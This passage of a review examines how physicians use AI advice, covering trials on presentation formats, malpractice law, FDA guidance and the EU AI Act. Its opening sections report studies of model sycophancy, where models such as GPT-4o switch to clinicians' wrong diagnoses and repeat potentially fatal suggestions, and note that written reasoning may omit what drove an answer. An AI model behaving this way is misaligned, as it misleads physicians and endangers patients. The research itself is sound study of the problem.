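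A model's advice often improves when it moves towards an expert's view. The expert's list raised the share of replies that included the correct diagnosis by 20 percentage points on average, although the models could have copied the diagnosis from the list. The researchers also wrote a misleading version that omitted the correct diagnosis and included next steps an inexperienced clinician might suggest. With that version, the share fell by 5 points on average, by 30 points for GPT-4o and by almost nothing for Gemini 3 Pro.

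Some of the misleading next steps could have harmed a patient. Each version answered each case 20 times, and on average the versions repeated 32% of the potentially fatal suggestions at least once. GPT-4o repeated 78% of them, and Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting repeated 11%. The percentages imply that there were only about 27 such suggestions. The versions repeated just 5% of them in more than half of their answers, so a physician who asked once would usually see fewer than 32% of them.

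In another experiment, the models chose a diagnosis and a clinician then argued for a different one. The table shows how often they switched.

| Model | Switched when the clinician was right | Switched when the clinician was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3 without reasoning | 94% | 75% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 12% | 7% |

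GPT-4o gave in almost every time, so a clinician could learn almost nothing from its agreement. Reasoning made GPT-5 and Qwen3 much better at resisting wrong arguments but much worse at accepting right ones. It also reduced the damage from misleading lists for both models, though not consistently for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across all the models, more reasoning did not reliably stop them from repeating harmful suggestions.

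GPT-5 without reasoning was more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis when it came with supporting reasons (46%) than when it was simply asserted (17%). The opposite was true of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which accepted 43% of wrong diagnoses that came with reasons and 74% of those that did not. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may examine an argument critically but treat a bare assertion as an authoritative judgement.

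The researchers added a statement to the prompt that the clinician was not confident in their own reasoning, and tested it on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models recovered the correct diagnoses they had missed when given the misleading list, and they kept the benefit of the expert list. This and two similar prompts also sharply reduced how often the models repeated mildly and moderately harmful suggestions, which they had been doing in most of their answers, but did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous ones.

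In August 2026, Zhu, Pan and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Qwen3.7-plus and Claude Sonnet 5 on 308 examination-style questions for *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026). When given an answer that differed from their own, all three models adopted it more often if it came from a specialist than from a medical student. The rates were 13% and 2% for GPT-4o, 14% and 4% for Claude, and 6% and 3% for Qwen.

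Giving GPT-4o a reason changed its answers much more often than citing a physician's rank. It abandoned 1% of its correct answers when someone proposed a wrong one without an argument, 4% when that person was a senior physician, and 31% when the wrong answer came with a plausible but false argument. With both the argument and the rank, it abandoned 39%. GPT-4o had written the false arguments itself, so they may have been unusually convincing to it. Sound arguments corrected 94% of its wrong answers, and a model that ignored physicians' arguments would lose those corrections.

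The number of physicians who disagreed also mattered. When one physician disagreed without naming another answer, the three models abandoned between 0% and 3% of their correct answers. When three physicians disagreed, GPT-4o abandoned 10%, Qwen 29% and Claude 40%. Adding that a current guideline supported the model's original answer cut all of these figures to below 1%, although the models had no way to check the guideline.

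The effect of claiming to be a physician varies. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) examines sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right, on 500 medical questions. Over several turns of conversation, the odds that a model gave in were 2.6 times as high for a physician as for a layperson. That would raise a rate of 3%, about the average for questions on treatment and management, to between 7% and 8%. But Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, found that claimed expertise mattered little when 14 models answered general factual questions. How confidently the user stated the opinion mattered more. Perhaps the results differ because a medical degree is better evidence on medical questions than on general ones. Even in medicine, the effect can reverse. When Zhu and colleagues repeated an objection to GPT-4o ten times, the model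 changed a correct answer at some point in 23% of conversations if the user simply disagreed, and in 10% if the user claimed to be a physician.

Most of this evidence comes from questions with a correct answer. To test a model on an open question, researchers could present the same case twice, once with a physician who leans towards surgery and once with one who leans towards waiting. If the model agrees with both, its agreement doesn't show which plan is better. A physician can run the same test in two separate conversations.

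Opinions can also reach a model without the physician typing them. A pasted chart may contain a colleague's assessment, as the later records did in the Boston emergency-room experiment.

### An example: the missing refusal

Suppose an otherwise healthy 66-year-old man with early prostate cancer has told his physician that he will not have surgery because he fears incontinence. The physician, who thinks surgery would be best, types a short summary that leaves out the refusal, adds "I'm leaning towards surgery" and asks whether the model agrees. The reply supports surgery and gives several sound reasons.

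When a physician states a leaning, the model's agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that, of 100 similar patients who have not ruled out surgery, surgery would suit 60 and monitoring would suit the other 40. Asked neutrally, a hypothetical model recommends surgery for 48 of the first group and 12 of the second. Surgery would therefore suit 80% of the patients for whom the model recommends it (48 of 60). If the physician mentions leaning toward surgery, the model recommends it for 57 of the first group and 34 of the second, and the share falls to 63% (57 of 91). The model's agreement should then raise the physician's confidence in surgery only from 60% to 63%, but a physician who treats it as an independent opinion will raise it to 80%.

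Even the 63% is irrelevant for the man who refused. Nobody told the model what he had said about surgery, so its answer would have been the same whatever he said. The answer might have included a question about what he wanted, or a note that the choice depends on his preferences, but a physician looking for confirmation could easily skip that line.

A better prompt would include the patient's refusal and the reason for it, leave out the physician's leaning, and ask what the options are. The reply could then compare monitoring with radiotherapy, including the risk of incontinence with each, which would give the physician something useful to discuss with the patient.

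## Which ways of presenting advice reduce uncritical acceptance?

In one trial, physicians made better diagnoses when a warning light showed how far to trust each piece of advice. In another experiment, physicians who saw a list of possible diagnoses accepted wrong ones more often. Researchers have tested most such measures on diagnosis, where they can count wrong answers. For questions with no single correct answer, the best direct evidence supports showing several plans and the conditions for choosing each one. But that evidence shows how complete physicians' plans were, not whether they thought critically about the advice.

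### Who goes first

A physician who reads a model's answer first may anchor on it, while one who decides first can compare the model's plan with their own. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders with 70 American physicians between December 2024 and January 2025. They reused the six vignettes and the scoring scheme from Goh and colleagues' diagnostic trial, and wrote a long custom prompt for GPT-4. In the AI-first group, physicians pasted in the case, read GPT-4's diagnoses and next steps, and then wrote their own. In the physician-first group, they wrote their answers, pasted them in with the case, and then kept or revised them. GPT-4 could also produce a table that compared its diagnoses with the physician's and criticised each one.

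Physicians scored an average of 85% when the AI went first, 82% when they went first, and 75% with ordinary references alone. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance (interval −1.7 to 7.6 points), and the trial was designed to detect a 10-point difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable decisions, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

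That advantage is not evidence that physicians thought more critically. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, so anything that moved physicians towards its answers would tend to raise their scores, whether or not they had weighed its reasons. The 75% also came from the physician-first group's own initial answers, so part of that group's improvement may have come from looking at the case again.

Having physicians answer first shows what they would have done without advice. After they read GPT-4's reply, their scores on actionable decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (about 8%). Eleven of the 12 falls were by one point out of four. Similar losses may have happened when the AI went first, but the trial could not detect them because those physicians had written nothing beforehand. In the physician-first group, 14 of the 43 physicians asked GPT-4 no further questions, yet all 14 changed something in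 their answers.

GPT-4's second opinion was also less independent than it looked. The prompt told GPT-4 to analyse the case before considering the physician's answer, but it had already been given that answer. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues compared GPT-4's analysis with the answers that physicians had written without AI. All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the analysis in 14 of 29 cases (48%) when GPT-4 had been given them, and in one of 29 (3%) when it had not. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The sample covered only two of the vignettes and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, but the difference for diagnoses is too large to put down to chance.

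This fits the earlier evidence that models' answers shift toward physicians' opinions. A physician who sees the same diagnoses in their own list and the model's may take the match as confirmation. In the physician-first group, 97% said GPT-4's recommendations had made them more confident in their list of diagnoses.

Software could avoid the problem by sending the model only the case, saving its answer, and then adding the physician's plan for comparison. A physician using an ordinary chatbot can do much the same by writing down a plan elsewhere and pasting in only the case.

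For open questions, there is a good argument for having the physician form a plan before seeing the model's answer, although this trial did not test it. Seeing GPT-4's answer first helped on cases where GPT-4 was usually right. But when a man with early prostate cancer has to choose between surgery and monitoring, a model has no such advantage over a physician who has talked to him. A physician who has already written down a plan and the patient's preferences can check the model's answer against both, even when there is no single correct answer.

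A third possibility is to give advice while the physician is still talking to the patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised test of this in spoken consultations and reports signs of over-reliance.

### Step-by-step reasoning or a list

A list of possible diagnoses should protect against anchoring by reminding the physician of the alternatives. Step-by-step reasoning should let the physician check each step against what they know. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In late 2025, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. A control group had no AI. The others saw advice that an early-2024 version of GPT-4 had written in one of three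 formats, with its mistakes left in.

| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with brief reasons | 65% for the first on the list, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
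| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was wrong as well as its diagnosis. For the list, a wrong diagnosis means the first of the five diagnoses was wrong.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 9.7 points higher than those who saw the list (interval 3.2 to 16.3). Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's mistakes, but the last column only partly supports this. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation, so the reasoning did not clearly make them more critical. They were much less critical when they saw the list.

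Step-by-step reasoning also helped partly because GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its steps. Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this influence by looking only at cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. Radiologists then scored 94% with step-by-step reasoning and 96% with the list. However, the percentages and group sizes imply that only eight cases remained, and with scores that high, GPT-4 had probably been right in nearly all of them. The comparison suggests that the format matters little when the advice is good, but it can't show what happens when the advice is bad. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage in a separate analysis of all 20 cases, which adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct.

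A list of five diagnoses made radiologists more likely to accept the first one. As a possible explanation, Spitzer and colleagues point to older research on fault trees, diagrams that break down the possible causes of a failure. People who see several named causes tend to think that the diagram is complete and overlook the ones it omits. That could explain why radiologists missed diagnoses that weren't on the list. It is a weaker explanation for three of the cases, in which the right diagnosis was second on the list. In those cases, radiologists may have accepted the first diagnosis because it was ranked first.

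When a clinical question has no single correct answer, showing the AI's reasoning step by step could help by exposing a value judgement, such as giving more weight to preventing a stroke than to avoiding a bleed. The physician can then ask whether the patient agrees, without needing an expert panel to decide which plan is right.

However, the steps a model writes down may not be the ones that produced its answer. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models justified their choices without mentioning the information that had driven them. It also cites a study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though many of the explanations contained errors. In the dermatology study described earlier, supportive citations also made physicians more likely to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong.

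### Warning signals

After Qazi and colleagues found that training did not stop physicians from accepting ChatGPT's errors, they tried warning physicians instead. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

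A randomly chosen group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The second was a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. According to the trial's registration, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average sets the colour:

- Red: below ChatGPT's usual accuracy
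- Orange: above its usual accuracy but below 100%
- Green: 100%

Only two of the three raters are therefore independent of ChatGPT.

Physicians who saw the cues scored an average of 7.6 points higher across all six cases than those who saw only the recommendations (interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the cues helped only with the three flawed recommendations, the gain on those was about 15 points. The cues probably did not make physicians suspicious of every recommendation, because that would have lowered their scores on the three sound ones. The trial can't show which cue helped, because no group saw just one.

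Inserted errors may also be unusually easy for such a light to catch. Other models will often detect an error that a researcher has introduced into a correct recommendation, but they are less likely to detect one that they would also have made.

The light has a more basic problem with open questions, because it shows how likely a recommendation is to be right, but these questions have no single right answer. Suppose experts are evenly split between surgery and monitoring for a patient, and ChatGPT, whose usual accuracy is 85%, recommends surgery. The table shows what the physician might see, using invented confidence ratings.

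| How the three models rate surgery | Ratings | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| All favour it | 95%, 90%, 94% | 93% | Orange |
| All consider it as good as monitoring | 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | Red |
| Two favour it and one does not | 100%, 95%, 30% | 75% | Red |

In the first row, the physician sees no sign that half of all experts would choose monitoring. Chandak and colleagues found that models usually repeat one answer even on cases that divide physicians, so this could easily happen. In the second row, surgery gets the same red as a dangerous overdose, and so would monitoring. A physician who often saw red beside good plans might learn to ignore it.

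A light can still be useful for the parts of an open question that have a right answer, such as the dose of a drug. For the choice itself, the physician needs a signal that the question is open. In the sepsis experiment described earlier, Sivaraman and colleagues used two criteria that could provide this signal without a known right answer. They counted a case as complex if their system found at least four plausible treatments, or if the plausible treatments differed widely. They suggest marking such cases on the screen and presenting the advice differently, but have not yet tested this with physicians. Their records support the second criterion better, because the drop in the quality of the system's advice in cases that met the first could have been due to chance.

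### Three ways to reflect disagreement

Another approach is to make the advice itself reflect the range of reasonable opinion. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a language model can do this:

- Overton pluralism means giving all the reasonable answers. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a substantial share of people would agree with it. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public considers acceptable at a given time.
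- Steerable pluralism means adapting the answer to a stated value or point of view, so that the advice follows from it.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would.

Suppose 18 of 25 physicians would recommend monitoring for a man with early prostate cancer and the other seven would recommend surgery. A model with Overton pluralism would describe both plans. If a physician told a steerable model that the man could not bear to live with an untreated tumour, it would explain why surgery might suit him. A model with distributional pluralism would recommend monitoring about 72% of the time and surgery about 28%.

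The last of these would be of little use to a physician who asks once, because the recommendation would depend on chance. Sorensen and colleagues propose it mainly for simulating a population, for example to try out a survey. It would be more helpful to tell the physician that 18 of 25 colleagues chose monitoring, but for most clinical questions nobody has asked physicians what they would choose.

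Steerable pluralism fits shared decision-making best because the advice can follow what the patient wants. But the physician has to find out the patient's preference before consulting the model. If the physician enters their own preference instead, the advice will follow that. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that broad categories can lead to stereotypes. For example, a prompt that gives only the patient's age might produce advice based on what older people supposedly want.

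Overton pluralism needs no information about the patient's values, so it suits a physician who has not yet discussed them with the patient. Its main danger is false balance, in which a model gives equal standing to a plan that almost every expert rejects. Sorensen and colleagues suggested in 2024 that models state how much support each answer has, but noted that language models were then poor at this.

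Researchers can already test models for all three kinds of pluralism in health. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) describes one dataset for this, VITAL, which has 13,601 situations that involve values and 5,245 multiple-choice questions, drawn from moral dilemmas, health surveys and opinion polls. Researchers can use it to measure how well a model reflects a range of views, but not what a physician does with the model's answer.

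Several AI advisers might also produce a range of answers. Bokov and colleagues tested a system in which one model plays several medical specialists, who write separate opinions and then revise a joint report. The researchers tested the quality of the reports, not their effect on physicians. They cite evidence that pressure to agree can suppress a correct minority view, so a physician with an open question may learn more from the separate opinions than from the joint report.

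### One recommendation or several options

Showing several options can help because a physician and patient can't discuss an alternative that neither of them has thought of. A physician who sees only one recommendation may also mistake it for the only defensible plan.

The sepsis experiment is the main evidence against giving physicians several options. They did somewhat worse with several options than with one recommendation, although the difference could be due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues' radiology result is also evidence against it. But neither experiment was a good test of listing options for an open question like the prostate cancer decision. Each radiology case had one right diagnosis. The sepsis lists gave estimated death rates, but not when each plan would be the better choice. Patients with septic shock are also usually too ill to choose between treatments, so the experiment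 couldn't test one of the main benefits of listing options, which is helping patients choose.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, tested advice that attaches conditions to each option. Their system, MedGPT Clinical Explorer, proposes several treatment plans and explains the conditions each depends on. In one example, the patient was a 68-year-old with scarred lungs who needed constant oxygen and whose lung cancer may have returned after surgery. The system put cautious local radiotherapy first. It offered more intensive treatment only if further tests supported it, and gentle palliative radiotherapy or supportive care if they did not. If the tests were inconclusive, it advised keeping to the cautious plan and reassessing later.

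In the experiment, 250 physicians from 98 institutions each wrote plans for nine patients: three without help, three with reference material retrieved by a search system, and three with the new system. Twenty senior physicians had written the scoring rules without seeing the answers. The rules allowed several acceptable plans for each case and specified when a plan would become unacceptable and where experts could reasonably disagree.

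| Help available | Average score out of 100 | Gain from the new system (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 12.9 (11.2 to 14.6) |
| Retrieved references | 61.1 | 5.2 (3.5 to 6.9) |
| Options with conditions | 66.3 | – |

The 5.2-point gain is the better estimate of what organising the advice into options can add, because the references came from the same knowledge base. Physicians with the new system gained most in describing the possible treatments and the conditions for each, where they scored 8.6 points higher than those with references.

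The experiment by Wang and colleagues is the most direct evidence that physicians can use several options on questions with more than one defensible answer, but it is much weaker evidence that they thought critically about those options. The scoring rules rewarded alternatives and conditions, which the system supplies, so a physician could score well by copying them. Wang and colleagues did not record which suggestions physicians adopted, changed or rejected. They also had no group that saw a single recommendation from the same system, so the experiment can't show whether several options work better than one.

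Caution is also warranted because AI models scored the plans and several authors work for Medlinker, a technology company. When three AI models checked 40 of the system's full reports, at least one model found a contradiction, a wrongly linked condition or an omission in 12. A physician who accepted every branch of such a plan would sometimes accept a mistake, and a detailed plan takes longer to check than a single recommendation.

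Sivaraman and colleagues suggest a compromise called progressive disclosure, in which the screen shows the most direct advice first and the physician can open further options. This would avoid the distraction that some physicians complained about, but a physician in a hurry may never open the other options. When the choice depends on the patient's preferences, a better first screen might show the recommendation with the fact most likely to change it. For the man with prostate cancer, it could recommend monitoring unless he would find it unbearable to leave the tumour in place. The physician would then have a reason to ask him before accepting the advice.

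## What do the law and regulators expect of a physician who gets AI advice?

The law leaves the decision, and the responsibility for it, with the physician. In principle, an American physician can choose either of two defensible plans without being liable, whatever an AI recommended. But in experiments, mock jurors tend to judge a physician more harshly after a bad outcome if the physician went against the AI's advice. Regulators focus on the software and rely on the physician being able to review and override its advice.

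### Malpractice and the respectable minority

A patient who sues for malpractice must prove that the physician owed them a duty of care, breached it, and injured them as a result. The dispute is usually about the breach. American courts traditionally asked whether the physician had done what physicians customarily do, but courts in some states now ask what a reasonable physician would have done. Each side brings its own expert witnesses, and the jury decides whom to believe. Most claims settle before a jury decides, for an amount that depends on what both sides think a jury would do.

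Many states also apply a "respectable minority" rule to questions on which physicians disagree. Under this rule, a physician is not negligent merely for choosing a plan that most colleagues would not have chosen, as long as a respectable minority of physicians supports it. States differ on how large that minority must be. Pennsylvania, for example, requires a considerable number of respected physicians. A language model's recommendation presumably doesn't count towards the minority, although studies cited in its answer might help to show that one exists.

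The rule protects little beyond the physician's choice of plan. A physician who makes a defensible decision to prescribe a blood thinner can still be liable for ignoring the patient's kidney failure when setting the dose. They can also be liable for not telling the patient about the alternatives, because informed consent is a separate legal duty.

### One case, four outcomes

Suppose a model recommends starting a blood thinner for the 72-year-old with atrial fibrillation after gallbladder surgery, and respected physicians would support either starting it or waiting.

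| | Patient does well | Patient is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Physician follows the advice and starts the drug | No injury, so no malpractice claim | The patient has a serious bleed. The physician can call experts who would also have started the drug, and can point to the AI's advice. |
| Physician rejects the advice and waits | No injury, so no malpractice claim | The patient has a stroke. The physician can call experts who would also have waited, but the patient's lawyer can point to the AI's advice. |

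Under the respectable minority rule, the physician should win both of the cases that could reach court. But the jury hears about the decision after the patient has had a stroke or a bleed. If the physician withheld the blood thinner and the patient had a stroke, a written recommendation to start the drug can make the stroke look avoidable, even though some patients have strokes while taking blood thinners. If the physician prescribed the drug and the patient bled, the same recommendation makes the decision look ordinary. A physician who prevents a bleed by rejecting bad advice gets no legal credit for it.

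The physician's overall legal risk also depends on how likely each plan is to cause harm:

chance of being held liable = chance of harm × chance of liability if harm occurs

Suppose that, after an injury, the chance of liability is 20% for a physician who followed the AI's advice and 30% for one who rejected it. If rejecting the advice cuts the chance of injury from 6% to 3%, it is still legally safer, because the overall chance of liability is 0.9% rather than 1.2%. On an open question, however, the physician often can't tell which plan is less likely to cause harm, so how a jury might see the AI's advice may matter more.

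### Experiments on AI treatment advice

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) ran the main experiment on treatment advice, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* They tested a prediction by the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen that physicians would increase their risk of liability by following AI advice to depart from standard care.

In March 2020, about 2,000 American adults read one of four versions of a story about a patient with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as high, and the physician accepted or rejected the recommendation. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. The researchers excluded about a third of them, mostly for failing comprehension checks.

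Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with new samples, including German physicians (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). German courts usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case, so physicians' judgements matter more there than jurors' do. The table groups the average ratings from both studies by the dose the patient received.

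| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | High dose, AI agreed | High dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints 6.07 as 60.07, an evident slip on a seven-point scale.)

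In 2020, the AI's agreement raised the American ratings by 1.22 points for either dose, while giving the standard dose raised them by 0.68. By 2023, the two effects had shrunk to 0.42 and 0.29 points. The wording of the question also changed, so the drop may not reflect a change in attitudes to AI. Among the Germans, the AI's agreement had a clear effect only for physicians judging the high dose and for other adults judging the standard dose. The other two differences could be due to chance.

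Both teams compare accepting advice with rejecting it. When the AI recommended the standard dose, accepting the advice was rated clearly more reasonable than rejecting it. When it recommended the high dose, the two choices were rated similarly, because a physician who rejected the advice went against the AI but gave standard care. So rejecting unusual advice did not protect the physician the way Price, Gerke and Cohen had expected.

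When a question has several defensible answers, each plan is accepted practice, so standard care doesn't favor one over another. If agreement with the AI still affects how a physician is judged, following its advice would be legally safer than rejecting it. This is an extrapolation, because neither study tested two accepted treatments. Participants also knew that the patient had come to harm, so they may have inferred that the rejected advice was right. In a real trial, an expert for the physician could explain that many colleagues would have made the same choice, which might reduce the AI's influence. The ratings also aren't verdicts, and even the lowest average in the table is close to the middle of the scale.

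### Experiments on missed diagnoses

Two later studies asked mock jurors about radiologists in cases that had a correct answer. In the first, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. According to *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by AZmed, which sells AI for radiology, 72.9% held the radiologist liable for the missed bleed if an AI had detected it, and 50.0% if the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%.

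Participants were less likely to hold the radiologist liable when they knew how often the AI was wrong. When they learned that half of the AI's alerts were false alarms, the share who held the radiologist liable for missing a bleed that the AI had detected fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) adds that when both had missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third once participants knew how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan. A physician who rejects AI advice on an open question can't show a jury a similar error rate, because there is no single correct answer to check the advice against. Evidence that other physicians or other models disagree with the advice might help the physician's defense instead.

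The second study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, examined how the radiologist had used the AI. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of mock jurors found fault with the radiologist who read the scan once, and 53% did when the radiologist read it twice. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* likewise concludes that how a clinician works with AI affects how people judge their liability. Physicians might also be faulted less on questions with no single correct answer if they wrote down their own plan before consulting a model, but this study did not test that.

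The experiments suggest that when a patient is injured, a physician who rejected AI advice faces somewhat more legal risk than one who followed it. They are much weaker evidence about treatment choices than about missed diagnoses, and they can't replace evidence from real verdicts. Some physicians already worry about the risk. One psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" Others worried about what might happen if their own assessment differed from the AI's.

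Sara Gerke, one of the scholars behind the original prediction, told Medical Economics (2025) that the safest use of AI for now is as "a confirmatory tool rather than a replacement for judgment". But a physician can't know beforehand whether the AI will confirm their plan, and if it doesn't, the disagreement may be on record. If the physician mentions the plan in the prompt, the model's answer may match it for that reason alone. Gerke also expects that as AI becomes more accurate and more common, jurors may come to see following it as the reasonable choice, even when its advice departs from standard care.

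### One recommendation or a list: the FDA's guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016, Congress excluded certain software for health professionals from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that it revised on 6 January and reissued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the four conditions for this exclusion. The software must:

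1. not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing
2. work from medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines
3. support the professional's decision or provide recommendations for it
4. let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The dispute over single recommendations concerns the third condition. Under the previous version, software that gave a single answer counted as a device. *FDA's Latest Twist on Digital Health Oversight Brings Big Shift* (2023), the law firm Cooley's analysis of that version, explains that the FDA feared physicians would over-rely on one suggestion and wanted software to offer a prioritised list of options.

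The FDA still holds that software fails the third condition if it gives a specific output or directive. But if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions, the agency no longer intends to enforce the rules for devices. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls the change significant but "a bit confusing".

In the guidance's atrial fibrillation example, software that gives the physician a prioritised list of treatments meets the third condition. Read literally, the new exception covers a single recommendation only when just one option is appropriate. It should therefore not apply if the software tells the physician only to start a blood thinner for the 72-year-old, because waiting is also appropriate.

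Some of the FDA's examples are hard to reconcile with that reading. One is software that assigns a patient with chronic low back pain to a single pathway, such as conservative treatment or referral to a spine surgeon, though physicians could defend either for many such patients. Another is software that drafts one treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, partly from the patient's preferences. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from another law firm, Covington, points out that the FDA does not explain how developers should decide when only one option is appropriate. A developer could therefore treat an open question as settled and show physicians one answer without FDA review.

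It isn't clear that requiring a list of options would protect physicians better, since those in the sepsis experiment chose no better with several options than with one. The FDA now relies more on the fourth condition. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the agency has moved its discussion of automation bias from the third condition to the fourth.

To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, how they built and tested it, and which patients the data came from. The output should also show relevant facts about the patient and anything missing or unexpected. Software for urgent decisions, such as a sepsis alert, fails this condition because the physician is unlikely to have time to review the advice, so it is still a device.

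All four conditions depend on what the developer intends the software to do. A general chatbot that its developer does not offer for diagnosis or treatment may not be a device, even if physicians use it for those purposes.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems that it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, those responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias, especially when the system provides recommendations for human decisions. They must be free to disregard or reverse its output in any particular situation.

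None of these requirements apply to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. National Law Review confirms that the later date applies to medical devices.

Even then, some medical AI may not have to meet Article 14's requirements. A system already on the market by the deadline can stay there without complying unless its design changes significantly. The Commission can also limit the requirements where medical device law already gives equivalent protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases. A general chatbot that a physician consults on their own initiative may never count as high-risk.

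*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias will be hard to enforce, and that the Act focuses on developers and so neglects how design and working conditions cause the bias. Awareness alone may also do little to prevent it, since training did not stop the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial from accepting ChatGPT's errors.

### Reviewing advice without an answer key

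Reviewing the basis for AI advice works best on the parts that can be right or wrong. A physician who sees what information the software used may notice that it had no kidney test for the patient with atrial fibrillation, or that its evidence came from people with a long-standing rhythm disorder. The FDA's recommendation to show what information is missing could also help with questions that have no single correct answer, if developers treat the patient's preferences as information the software needs.

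However, the FDA's fourth condition and Article 14 concern what the software lets a physician do, and neither ensures that the physician reviews anything. The FDA excludes urgent decisions because they leave too little time for review, but a routine decision in a busy clinic may leave little more. In the Chinese trial of PreA, specialists spent about 15 seconds on each of the chatbot's reports.

A careful review may not help much either, because there are sound reasons both for starting the blood thinner and for waiting. A useful review has to consider the plan the software did not recommend, but software that gives a single recommendation doesn't show that plan. For open questions, then, the FDA's exception matters most if developers interpret "clinically appropriate" loosely.

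Liability may also discourage physicians from acting on their review. Article 14 would let them override the AI, and the FDA expects them to use their own judgement, but the mock-juror studies suggest that an override could count against them if the patient is harmed. The obvious precaution is to record why the patient needed a different plan, although it is unclear how much weight a jury would give that record.

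Informed consent may be a better safeguard for open questions, because a court can enforce it by asking whether the physician explained the alternatives and their risks, without deciding which plan was right. The duty also requires a conversation that a physician who defers to a model might otherwise skip. But patients can usually sue only after an injury. A man with early prostate cancer who would have chosen monitoring had he been told about it has little basis for a lawsuit if his surgery goes well.
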